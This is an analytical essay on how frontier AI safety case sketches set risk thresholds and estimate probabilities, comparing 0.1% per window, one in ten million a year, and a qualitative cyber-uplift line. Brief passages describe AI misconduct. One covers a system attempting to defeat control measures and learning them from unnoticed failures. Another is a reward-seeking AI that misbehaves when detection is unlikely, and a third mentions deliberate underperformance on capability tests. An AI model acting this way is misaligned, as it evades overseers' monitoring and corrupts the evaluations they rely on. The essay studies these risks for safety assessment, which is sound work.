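# Risk acceptance criteria and probability estimates in frontier AI safety case sketches

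## What a safety case sketch claims and what a risk acceptance criterion is

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should believe that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written them for decades. Since 2024, researchers have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have published illustrative cases, known as sketches or templates, which show how a developer might argue that such a model is safe to release. Many of these conclude that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, but they mostly leave open how much risk would be unacceptable and how much the system poses.

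### Where safety cases come from

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Before that, regulators wrote rules and operators complied with them. Under the new approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator, who knows the plant best, has to show how it meets that goal. Other industries followed, often after disasters of their own. Offshore oil did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence of the method's effectiveness is lacking, and that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of a Royal Air Force Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006 showed.

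Most writers on AI take their definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56 of the UK Ministry of Defence. In the wording that Habli and colleagues quote, the argument and evidence must justify the belief that a system is "acceptably safe" for a stated use in a stated environment. "Acceptably" matters because nobody who writes a safety case claims that the risk is zero. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" as interchangeable. The conclusion of a safety case is therefore about an amount of risk, even when it does not state the amount.

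In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator, uses it to decide whether the system goes ahead. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the developer has argued otherwise. The case's conclusion is only useful if the decision-maker can act on it.

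### From claim to evidence

Authors usually draw the argument as a tree of boxes. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence to lay out the case that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A claim is a statement about the system or the world. Evidence supports a claim directly, and can be test results, expert opinion, development logs or a mathematical proof. An argument links a claim to the smaller claims or evidence below it. Safety engineers also use a longer-established notation, Goal Structuring Notation, which has six kinds of box but follows the same principle.

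A safety case sketch relies mainly on two kinds of step, decomposition and substitution. In decomposition, the author splits a broad claim into parts. "The model poses no cyber risk" becomes a list of particular ways in which attackers might use it, with a claim that each one is harmless. This only works if the list is complete, so the author adds a side-claim that it is. Goemans and colleagues note that they also assume, in their own example, that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. In substitution, the author replaces a claim that is hard to check with one that is easier to check. "The model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the model failed this set of vulnerability-finding tasks", with a side-claim that the tasks resemble real conditions. The author can also add defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence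 for it.

The top claim in such a tree is about unacceptable risk, while a claim near the bottom is that the model scored no higher on a test than a cybersecurity apprentice would. A test score doesn't measure the probability of harm or the number of victims, so somewhere between these claims the author has to decide which score corresponds to which risk, and how much risk is unacceptable.

### Why the AI Security Institute publishes sketches

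Several of the sketches come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, or from its partners. In 2024 AISI explained why it wanted to publish them. It held that the models of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause the most severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so tests showing this were enough. Much stronger models might need other kinds of argument, and AISI thought it was not yet possible to write full safety cases for them. But it thought it could learn what such cases might look like by working out, for one safety method at a time, the argument and the evidence it would need. The results might later serve as building blocks, and would meanwhile help show where research was missing.

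AISI wrote that "we should not expect safety case sketches in 2024 to be high-confidence". Every known method for controlling very capable systems rests on unanswered research questions, so anyone writing a sketch has to assume the results of experiments that nobody has run. Much of the evidence would also be negative, such as the failure of a red team, a group that attacks the system on purpose, to break the safeguards. That failure is strong evidence only if the team is skilled and motivated, which needs a separate argument. Researchers also disagree widely about how likely severe harm is and whether particular methods work. AISI treated the disagreement as a reason to publish, since other people can scrutinise and improve an argument once it is written down in detail.

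The Institute distinguishes sketches from templates in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later post on its website by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues. A sketch is a best guess at the argument for a particular system, while a template is a rough argument that developers can fill in for their own systems. The guessed details of a sketch make holes in the argument easier to find but make the sketch less widely applicable. The post also lists things the Institute does not yet know, including how to specify the top-level claim of a safety case and how to quantify confidence in an argument.

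However, low confidence is one of several shortcomings, and a reader who knows only that a sketch is tentative does not know what its conclusion lacks.

### Limit, estimate and confidence

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use this definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer it to the looser definition in the general management standard ISO 31000, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and can include good outcomes. Under the Guide 51 definition, "a 1% chance" describes a risk only when the harm and the time period are specified.

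A risk acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed before the assessment, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If the rule is a level of risk, it is called a risk threshold. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Other criteria set no level of risk. A regulator might accept a risk because the operator uses the best available technology, or because the people exposed have consented. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds are a proxy for risk and express neither the likelihood nor the severity of harm.

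A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how large it would be, while a risk acceptance criterion sets how much harm people should put up with. Better data can improve the estimate, but no data can settle the criterion, which depends on how people weigh harms against benefits, how much they are willing to spend on safeguards, and how they want to treat uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues call these normative trade-offs and consider regulators the most legitimate people to make them.

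Finally, confidence is the degree of belief that the argument supports its conclusion. Readers can easily confuse it with the estimate, since both may be percentages. Buhl, Sett and colleagues separate the two in their outline of a safety case, which puts the requirement the system must meet under "objectives" and the developer's confidence in each claim, and in the conclusion, under "arguments".

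A hypothetical conclusion that states a criterion, an estimate and a confidence level might read: "We accept a yearly chance of at most 1 in 10,000 that the system causes an event killing 1,000 people; we estimate the chance at 1 in 50,000; and we are 90% confident in the argument behind that estimate." A board of directors can use this to make a decision, because it knows that the estimate is a fifth of the limit and that there is 10% doubt about the argument behind it.

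Without the limit, the board would still know that the yearly chance of a thousand deaths is about 1 in 50,000, and it could compare this system with another. But it could not say whether the developer had met its own standard, because there would be none. If the directors chose a standard at this point, they would already know which ones allow the release. Koessler and colleagues list protection against this sort of motivated reasoning among the arguments for setting thresholds.

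If the conclusion includes the limit but not the estimate, it states only that the risk is under the limit, with 90% confidence. The board can no longer see the margin, since a chance of 1 in 10,001 and a chance of 1 in a million would both pass. It also can't add up the risks of several systems. Five systems at 1 in 50,000 each have a combined yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000, which is the whole limit, but a board that knows only that each system is below the limit can't see this. Without the estimate, a regulator with a stricter standard, say 1 in 100,000, couldn't tell that the system fails it.

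The statement of confidence is needed because comparing the estimate with the limit settles whether the risk is acceptable only if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is sound and the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 50,000, and a 10% chance that it is unsound and the yearly chance is p. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 1/50,000 + 0.1 × p, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 10,000 if p is greater than about 1 in 1,200. With 99.9% confidence in the argument, p would have to be greater than about 8% to exceed the limit. A 10% chance that the argument is unsound does not imply a 10% chance of catastrophe, since a system can be harmless even if its developer has argued for this badly. But a board that does not know about the doubt will not ask how high the risk could be if the argument fails, or whether to demand more evidence before it signs.

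### The UK nuclear limits

Writers on AI often cite the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for an example of a numerical risk acceptance criterion. Koessler and colleagues report that the risk of death of a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000 per plant-year. Ziosi and colleagues give the same figures in the same unit.

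The numbers are right but the unit is wrong. In ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014, revised 2020), the two figures limit the chance per year that any one person off the site dies as a result of radiation from accidents there. The analyst has to find the hypothetical person most at risk and add up the contributions from every facility on the site, so the limits are the same however many plants the site has. The word "plant" may come from a neighbouring target, which uses the same pair of numbers to limit how often per year a single facility has accidents that would give somebody off the site a radiation dose above 1,000 millisieverts. ONR calculates that a facility that only just met all its accident-frequency limits would expose a person off the site to a risk of death of around 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of what the whole site may impose.

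The three regions come from an older framework, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). A risk between the two limits is tolerable provided the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable". The general framework has a higher upper limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year from all activities on the site.

A limit on one person's risk does not limit the size of a disaster. If 1,000 people living near a site each ran a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, one of them would die every ten years on average, and no individual would be over the limit. ONR therefore has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more, immediately or eventually, with an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 a year and a lower one of 1 in 10,000,000. The invented sentence above allowed a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for an event killing 1,000 people, which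 is ten times ONR's upper limit for accidents killing 100 or more.

Inspectors do not decide by these numbers alone. Most of the targets have no legal force, and ONR describes them as an aid to inspectors' judgement. An operator who meets the upper limit still has to reduce the risk further wherever that is reasonably practicable. Inspectors should not let an operator get under a limit by refining a calculation, because a small change in an estimate "does not make an unsafe situation safe". If an estimate only just meets a target, they should take a pessimistic view of it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, keeps both figures for individual risk but renames the lower one the "regulatory focus level". Under the draft, a safety case should also identify where knowledge is uncertain and make its assumptions cautious enough to give the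 required confidence in its claims.

### The complaint about the sketches

The reader of a frontier AI sketch usually has much less. Feakins and colleagues find that the vast majority of safety case analyses in this field are qualitative. AISI's cyber template, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, does not consider what appropriate thresholds might be and points to then-ongoing talks between governments.

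The complaint against the sketches is that they call a risk acceptable without defining how much risk would be acceptable or estimating how much there is. The missing estimate is easy to excuse, because an estimate needs evidence and the evidence in a sketch is hypothetical. The missing limit is harder to excuse, because a developer can choose a limit before running any tests. In ordinary safety engineering, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, people set the acceptable level of risk before they write the safety argument.

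## Two 2024 papers with example thresholds: 0.1% and one in ten million

Two early papers on frontier AI safety cases give example numbers for the acceptable level of risk. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) used a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Seven months later, Buhl and colleagues used a yearly chance of one in ten million. These numbers are so far apart that a system could be well within the first limit and far outside the second.

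### 0.1% per deployment window

Clymer and colleagues' definition of a safety case requires the estimated probability that the system causes a catastrophe during the deployment window to be below an acceptable threshold, "for example, 0.1%". This requirement has the form of a risk threshold because it specifies a harm, a period and a limit.

The terms are loosely defined, however. A catastrophe is devastation of "a specified severity", for which the paper suggests billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It counts only if it would have been unlikely without the AI's direct involvement. The deployment window is how long the system runs before regulators must reassess it, and the paper doesn't give a length. The paper is clear that the limit applies to what it calls a macrosystem rather than one copy of a model, such as the millions of instances of GPT-4 that OpenAI runs, together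 with the contractors who review flagged outputs.

### The aviation risk matrix

Clymer and colleagues advise regulators to set lower probability thresholds for worse outcomes. They borrow a risk matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The matrix is a table with five levels of probability down the side, from "extremely improbable" to "frequent", and five levels of severity along the top, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". An assessor places each risk in one of the 25 cells, and the cell's colour shows whether the organisation has to act.

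ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023) has an example risk matrix in which each cell is intolerable, tolerable or acceptable. The highest tolerable probability drops one level with each step up in severity, from "frequent" for a minor outcome to "occasional" for a major one, "remote" for a hazardous one and "improbable" for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic outcome is never simply acceptable, and a manager may have to sign it off even when it is "extremely improbable".

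This example describes probability levels in words. "Improbable" means very unlikely and not known to have happened, and "extremely improbable" means almost inconceivable. ICAO presents its tables as examples only and expects each organisation's top management to decide which cells to accept. An AI developer could copy the rule that worse outcomes must be less likely, but the example gives no numerical thresholds.

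The severity columns would need to change too. ICAO's worst category is a destroyed aircraft and multiple deaths. Clymer and colleagues suggest that AI risks might range from 10 to 100 lives lost up to "total human disempowerment", all of which would fall into ICAO's top column. They want a much lower threshold for disempowerment but don't say how much lower or propose a rule for setting it. One simple rule would hold the expected number of deaths constant. If the limit were 0.1% for an event that kills 1,000 people, it would be one in a million for an event that kills a million, and about one in eight billion for one that kills everyone.

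ICAO acknowledges weaknesses in risk matrices. Different people may rate the same risk differently, and one level may contain risks of very different sizes. Some organisations copy another's matrix without adapting it. Others adjust the definitions or the data until the risk falls in the green zone, where no action is required.

Clymer and colleagues also want regulators to turn guidelines into hard standards where they can. In their aviation example, a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles at a specified reliability. Their AI example, based on a policy of the developer Anthropic, contains no numbers. Roughly, a system is "likely safe" if it cannot replicate on its own, or if the company secures the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and monitors its actions well enough.

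### Ratings that depend on the limit

Most of the paper catalogues arguments a developer could make, such as that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from doing so, that it behaves well although it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The paper rates sixteen example arguments on their practicality, their maximum strength and how well they scale to more capable systems.

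An argument's maximum strength is rated strong if it could bring the risk of catastrophe below acceptable levels by itself, moderate if it could do so in combination with others of similar strength, and weak if it can only supplement stronger arguments. All these definitions refer to "acceptable levels", and the only level given is the example of 0.1%.

The ratings would change with the limit. An argument showing that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 5,000 would be strong under a limit of 0.1%, but under a limit of one in ten million it would leave 2,000 times too much risk, and the developer would need other arguments. The number of moderate arguments needed would also change. If each one independently cut the risk tenfold, a developer starting from a 10% risk would need two to reach 0.1% and six to reach one in ten million. Six independent arguments about the same system would be hard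 to find.

The authors rate tests for dangerous capabilities as potentially strong, because a developer can show that a system falls well short of the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe. Their example is GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause one. But they add that developers can hardly rule out later improvements, such as better software around the model, that would make a system dangerous. A wide safety margin might cover this uncertainty at a threshold of 0.1%, but at one in ten million the developer would need far better evidence about how much such improvements could add.

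### The worked example

In the sixth section of their paper, Clymer and colleagues show how a developer might assemble a complete safety case. The developer describes the system and its deployment, lists unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the setting and divides the system into subsystems. It then assesses the risk from each subsystem acting alone and from several acting together. They lay the argument out as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims such as "All AI system weights will remain on lab servers".

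Assigning probabilities is optional. A developer could estimate the probability that each claim is valid and combine these into a final risk estimate, as evaluators have done with safety cases for some NASA spacecraft. The authors give the rules for combining them. For two claims that must both hold,

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true. For two claims of which one is enough,

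P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)].

These are ordinary rules of probability, but the authors do not apply them. The text of the worked example assigns no probability to any claim, so there is no final estimate to compare with 0.1%.

Even a 0.1% threshold would be demanding. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims that must all hold, each needs a probability of about 99.99% for the conclusion to reach 99.9%. If each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only about 90% likely. The remaining 10% is the probability that at least one claim is false, and the system may be harmless even then. Multiplying probabilities through the tree therefore gives an upper bound on the risk, provided the tree is sound.

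The authors come closer to a calculation when they consider subsystems that might cause a catastrophe alone. If each of n subsystems had an independent probability p of doing so, the overall risk would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a million subsystems, p would have to be about one in a billion to keep the total at 0.1%. The authors reject this formula because a developer would react to failed attempts. In their simplified version, the company withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one making a serious attempt, so a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before the company catches one. If attempts are independent, the probability of this is

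P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

A developer could estimate both quantities by having the system attack a mock-up of its controls. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, the developer catches 50%, and the other 49% fail unnoticed. The probability that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is then 1/51, or about 2%. The risk would stay under 0.1% if the chance of any competent attempt during the window were below about 5%. The authors note that attempts are not independent, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn how the controls work, and they suggest giving it some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

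These numbers are invented, since the authors put none into the formula. An appendix does contain one numerical example, about an AI that cares only about its reward. If the AI gets 0.9 for behaving, at most 1 for misbehaving undetected and nothing if the developer catches it, misbehaving has a higher expected reward only when the chance of detection is below 10%. That calculation predicts what the AI would choose, and a developer would need further steps to estimate the risk to the public.

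### One in ten million a year

Buhl and colleagues give their threshold in a table that sketches each part of a safety case for a hypothetical system. The system has a trillion parameters, was trained using 10^26 operations, and is available to anyone with a free online account. Its developer has to show that it does not pose unacceptable risk, defined as a probability of at least 10^-7 (one in ten million) a year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. In the text, they use the same figure as an example of a typical objective.

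The one-in-ten-million threshold is more complete than the 0.1% one because it specifies both the period and the size of the harm. But the authors offer the sketch only to show what a safety case might look like, and they don't claim that such a case would be sound. They don't explain why they chose the figure, and it doesn't match their own definition of catastrophic risk, whose examples are tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

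The evidence in the table would not show that the system meets the limit. It includes expert advice on which capabilities should count as red lines, the results of capability tests, a report from outside red-teamers and a forecast of later improvements. The argument is that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm. A developer might establish that convincingly without learning whether the yearly chance of a thousand deaths was one in a million, which is over the limit, or one in a billion, which is within it.

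Limits in other industries vary too widely to settle the figure either. Koessler and colleagues, a group that included three of the five Buhl authors, had already reported that acceptable yearly probabilities for an event with 1,000 deaths range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British regulators draw the line for unacceptable risk at 1 in 10,000 a year for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators draw it at one in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' table is a thousand times stricter than the British one and a hundred times laxer than the Swiss one. It equals the lower of the British nuclear regulator's two figures for accidents that kill 100 people or more, but that figure is the level below which a risk is broadly acceptable, whereas the table's limit is the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

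Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and Koessler and colleagues found few that had systematically weighed costs against benefits. The researchers think AI may need such an analysis, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits.

Buhl and colleagues think an early safety case may have a broad qualitative objective, such as not posing unacceptable risk, rather than a figure like theirs. It may also cover only a few kinds of risk and use proxies such as capability thresholds. As methods improve, they think objectives should probably move towards direct measures of risk, with separate limits for particular risks, as in nuclear energy. Their own table already sets a numerical limit on deaths, although it sketches an early safety case for a present-day system. The cyber template, which Buhl and Schuett helped to write, has a qualitative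 objective.

Buhl and colleagues also mention comparative objectives. For example, developers of self-driving cars often aim to show that their car is at least as safe as a human driver. This avoids having to choose an absolute number, but it requires a baseline, and none exists for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Buhl and colleagues expect regulators to set the objective in most cases, whatever its form. If a developer chooses its own, they want reviewers to examine the choice.

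### Comparing the two limits

The two papers consider harms of similar size, thousands of deaths in one and 1,000 or more in the other. Comparing their thresholds therefore depends mostly on the length of the deployment window, which Clymer and colleagues do not specify.

| Deployment window | 0.1% per window, as a yearly chance | Compared with one in ten million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | about 1.2% | about 120,000 times higher |
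| 3 months | about 0.4% | about 40,000 times higher |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 10,000 times higher |
| 5 years | about 0.02% | about 2,000 times higher |

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month window might suit AI because it matches the business year, although they note that an attacker might need several years to develop a biological weapon. With that window, a developer that estimated its risk at 1 in 100,000 would be at one hundredth of one paper's 0.1% limit and 100 times the other's limit of one in ten million.

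If ten independent systems each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, they would together cause one a century on average. At one in ten million each, they would cause one every million years on average. Either limit might be defensible, depending on the systems' expected benefits, but neither paper contains that argument.

### Why nobody could observe one in ten million

It is much easier for a developer to choose a strict limit than to show that a system meets it, and a simple calculation illustrates how little a record without failures helps.

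Suppose a system has a probability p of causing such an event each year, and the years are independent. The chance of n years passing without an event is then (1 − p)^n. An observer can rule out a value of p with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%. For large n, that happens at p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n years without an event, the observer can be 95% confident that the yearly probability is below about 3/n.

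Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. If none of 1,500 patients has a certain reaction, the reaction could still affect up to 1 patient in 500.

The rule requires 3,000 system-years without a catastrophe for a limit of 0.1% a year, and 30 million for a limit of one in ten million. With 100 separate frontier systems always in operation, that would take 30 years for the first limit and 300,000 years for the second.

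Running many copies of a model doesn't shorten the wait by much, because the limits in both papers apply to the system as a whole and copies of one model share its weaknesses. A million copies running for 30 years therefore don't provide 30 million system-years of evidence. Clymer and colleagues worry most about correlated failures, in which many copies misbehave at once, for example because the same trick works on all of them. If a single trick would defeat every copy, a million copies without a failure are hardly better evidence than one. Developers also keep replacing their models, and a good record for one model doesn't show that a more capable successor is safe.

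The same arithmetic applies to laboratory tests. If a developer tries a million inputs and sees no dangerous failure, the true rate could still be three in a million. At that rate, a system that handled a billion similar inputs could fail 3,000 times. Clymer and colleagues illustrate this with cars, because far more cars are on the road than manufacturers can stress-test.

The 3/n figure is only an upper bound on the rate. After three years without an event, that bound is 100%, which is no help. An analyst who wants a best guess has to start from a prior belief about p. Two standard priors meant to express complete ignorance give yearly estimates of 20% and 12.5% from that record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such priors can lead to conflicting advice when the data contain no events. They recommend using all the available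 information, because deliberately cautious estimates can backfire in later calculations.

For an event this rare, that information has to come from a model of how the harm would arise. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a car with an independent brake system for each tyre, so that the driver can stop unless all the systems fail together. Suppose that a simpler car has two independent brake systems, and that each fails once in 10,000 uses. Both would fail together once in 100 million uses. Showing that one system is that reliable takes about 30,000 uses without a failure, while testing the pair directly would take about 300 million. The one in 100 million figure comes from multiplying the two failure rates, and it is wrong if the same fault can disable both systems.

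An AI developer could similarly split the path to a disaster into steps and estimate, for example, how many people attempt an attack, how many of them the system helps, and how often the attack succeeds. The later models of misuse take this form. But Koessler and colleagues caution that there is little data from past incidents, so these estimates have to come largely from modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable.

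A strict limit also leaves less room for doubt about the model itself. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, the developer can stay under 0.1% a year as long as the risk in that case is below about 10%. To stay under one in ten million, that risk would have to be below 1 in 100,000, and showing this by observation would take 300,000 system-years without an incident.

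## The 2024 cyber template and its reasons for a qualitative threshold

In November 2024, a few weeks after Buhl and colleagues used a limit of one in ten million a year, Goemans and colleagues published their cyber template and explained why they preferred a qualitative threshold to a numerical one. They gave fairly good reasons for not estimating the probability of harm, but much weaker reasons for not stating a numerical limit.

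### From the top claim to a test score

The template sets out an inability argument, which is that a hypothetical system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm, even with no safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose it as the simplest and best understood kind of safety argument. They chose cyberattacks because researchers already understood fairly well how the harm comes about.

The template only outlines its top-level claim, that the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. This claim splits into domains, such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The template follows the cyber branch and divides it into conventional attacks, which use well-understood techniques, and novel attacks, which don't resemble anything known.

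A developer cannot test a system for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it promises to monitor the system after release, revise the safety case if something new appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could occur before the monitoring catches it, especially if the model is open and other people have copied it. They also note that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw its product.

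For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The template works through one in full, in which the system helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, those that require the least skill. They reason that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

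The developer then needs tasks that it can run. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the player has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The challenges are easy to score because the player either finds the text or doesn't. To interpret the scores, the developer has to know how people at different skill levels perform without the AI. It also has to show that its testers got the system's best performance, using good prompts, tools and extra training, and that the system didn't underperform on purpose.

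If all of this holds, the system's score below the threshold shows that it can't help a non-expert to attack infrastructure. If the same is true of the other risk models, the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which is the claim at the top of the tree.

### The apprentice line

Goemans and colleagues introduce a working acceptance criterion about halfway down the argument. The risk model includes the claim that the system "cannot uplift" a technical non-expert. In discussing the tasks, they define this to mean that the system can't raise the non-expert's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above.

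The technical non-expert has some technical background but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, like a data analyst or an engineer. The apprentice is someone with one to three years of professional experience, a less-skilled hacker for hire, or an opportunistic criminal. Both have a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks for the operation, so they differ mainly in skill. They are the second and third of seven tiers, which run from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state.

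The apprentice line decides whether the system passes, so it serves as an acceptance criterion, but Goemans and colleagues introduce it as a definition. They don't argue that the danger would be unacceptable if non-experts could perform like apprentices, or acceptable if non-experts fell just short. Developers are expected to determine which risk models are unacceptable and justify their selection, for instance by citing risk modelling from authoritative third parties.

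The cyber template's threshold is still more definite than some that companies use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which companies use for AI help with biological weapons, identify a real concern but are not quantitative enough to enforce consistently. A reviewer of the cyber template can at least compare a score with an apprentice's.

Between an attacker's skill and a level of risk, however, several quantities are missing. The remedy in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is to divide the path from a capability to a harm into steps and to estimate each one. For the template's example, a very crude version would be

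extra successful attacks a year = N × (q − p),

where N is the number of attempts that non-experts make each year, p is their chance of success without the system and q is their chance with it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a non-expert succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and an apprentice once in 10,000. If non-experts make 1,000 attempts a year, a system that lifted all of them to apprentice level would add 0.09 successful attacks a year, or about one every 11 years. If they make 10 attempts a year, it would add about one every 1,100 years. With a limit of 0.1% a year, the first risk is 90 times the limit and the second is just below it, but the apprentice threshold gives the same result for both.

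A system could also stay below the line and still be dangerous. If it raised the chance of success to 9 in 100,000, just short of the apprentice's level, it would pass, but with 1,000 attempts a year it would add 0.08 successful attacks, 80 times the limit. Or it might leave everyone's skill unchanged and let criminals attack more often. Suppose apprentices now make 500 attempts a year and succeed about once in 20 years. If a system let them make 5,000 attempts a year, they would succeed about once in two years, though none would have moved up a tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their conclusion and call for a better account of uplift that covers larger or more frequent attacks.

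The template also doesn't specify the severity of the harm. It defines cyber risk as the potential for injury, damage to property or the environment, or interference with someone's rights as a result of a cyberattack. This definition covers both a stolen password and a regional blackout, and it doesn't mention probability.

A good defence of the template is that a system that gives attackers no help adds no risk, so q equals p and the system passes under any limit. When a system is far too weak to be useful to an attacker, its developer doesn't need to know exactly how much risk would be too much. But this argument gets weaker as systems improve and the margin shrinks. Goemans and colleagues recommend "sufficiently conservative" capability thresholds, because real attackers may get more out of a system than the testers did. How conservative the thresholds need to be depends on how much risk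 is acceptable, which Goemans and colleagues don't settle.

### Reasons for and against a number

Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because nobody could yet reliably evaluate a quantitative one. They thought that tying test results to a number would make the assessment look more exact and rigorous than anyone could yet make it. They also say that setting the acceptable level of risk is a normative exercise, since it depends on a system's benefits, and their method presumes that someone else has already done this. They admit that qualitative thresholds leave a lot of room for interpretation, but consider them the most intellectually honest choice given current methods.

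For the claim about reliability, the template cites a June 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues, which contains the fullest discussion of the question. Schuett co-wrote both papers. One of the Koessler paper's examples of a risk threshold concerns cybercrime. A company might require that the likelihood of criminals using its system to cause a certain amount of economic damage not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

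Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they are more principled than capability thresholds, because they directly address the harm people care about, whereas a capability matters only if it leads to harm. A risk threshold also guards against motivated reasoning and gives risk estimates a purpose. Without one, no estimate would require a company to change what it does.

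The main argument against quantitative risk thresholds is that the risks of frontier AI are extremely difficult to estimate. Incentives can make the estimates worse, because a company that must stay below a number has a reason to produce a low one. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that experts shared both concerns. It ran in the autumn of 2024, and 166 of the 379 people invited took part. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), the average was 1.44 for the concern that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold and 1.23 for the concern that reliable estimation methods are lacking. A participant in a parallel public consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

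Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use these to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk thresholds would inform decisions but not determine them, though companies could use them more directly if risk estimates become more reliable.

With the invented numbers above, a company could apply the compromise by limiting the added chance of a successful attack to 0.1% a year. If it expects 1,000 attempts a year, the system may raise the chance of success per attempt by at most one in a million. The capability threshold then has to be barely above what a non-expert can do alone, and far below apprentice level. The apprentice line is the right threshold for this limit only if there are about 11 attempts a year. A company that did this calculation might still choose the apprentice line, but it would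 know how many attempts it was assuming.

This calculation relies on the same unreliable estimates that made people avoid risk thresholds. But the company would make the estimate once, before it has a finished product that it wants to sell, and outside experts could dispute the number of attempts without access to the model.

The template follows only the last step of the compromise, relying on a capability threshold that is not based on a risk threshold. Goemans and colleagues cite Koessler and colleagues' point about reliability but leave aside their recommendation to define risk thresholds anyway.

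Schuett's later work still supports a role for risk thresholds. The experts in his survey agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (an average of 1.22) and, more weakly, that companies should use them to set capability thresholds (0.56). They were neutral on average (0.00) about whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they didn't trust the estimates. They were much more supportive (1.49) of companies examining a system further if it exceeds one.

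Survey participants also split on whether companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Those from the private sector were about neutral (−0.08), while the others tended to agree (0.70). These results only reflect people who were willing to fill in a long questionnaire about thresholds, and Schuett and colleagues note that the survey itself may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

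Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), including Schuett, go further in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts in Oxford. They recommend numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible, and scenarios that describe the harm in words where the error bars would be unacceptably large. Their last resort is tiers based on capabilities alone, which is roughly what the cyber template has.

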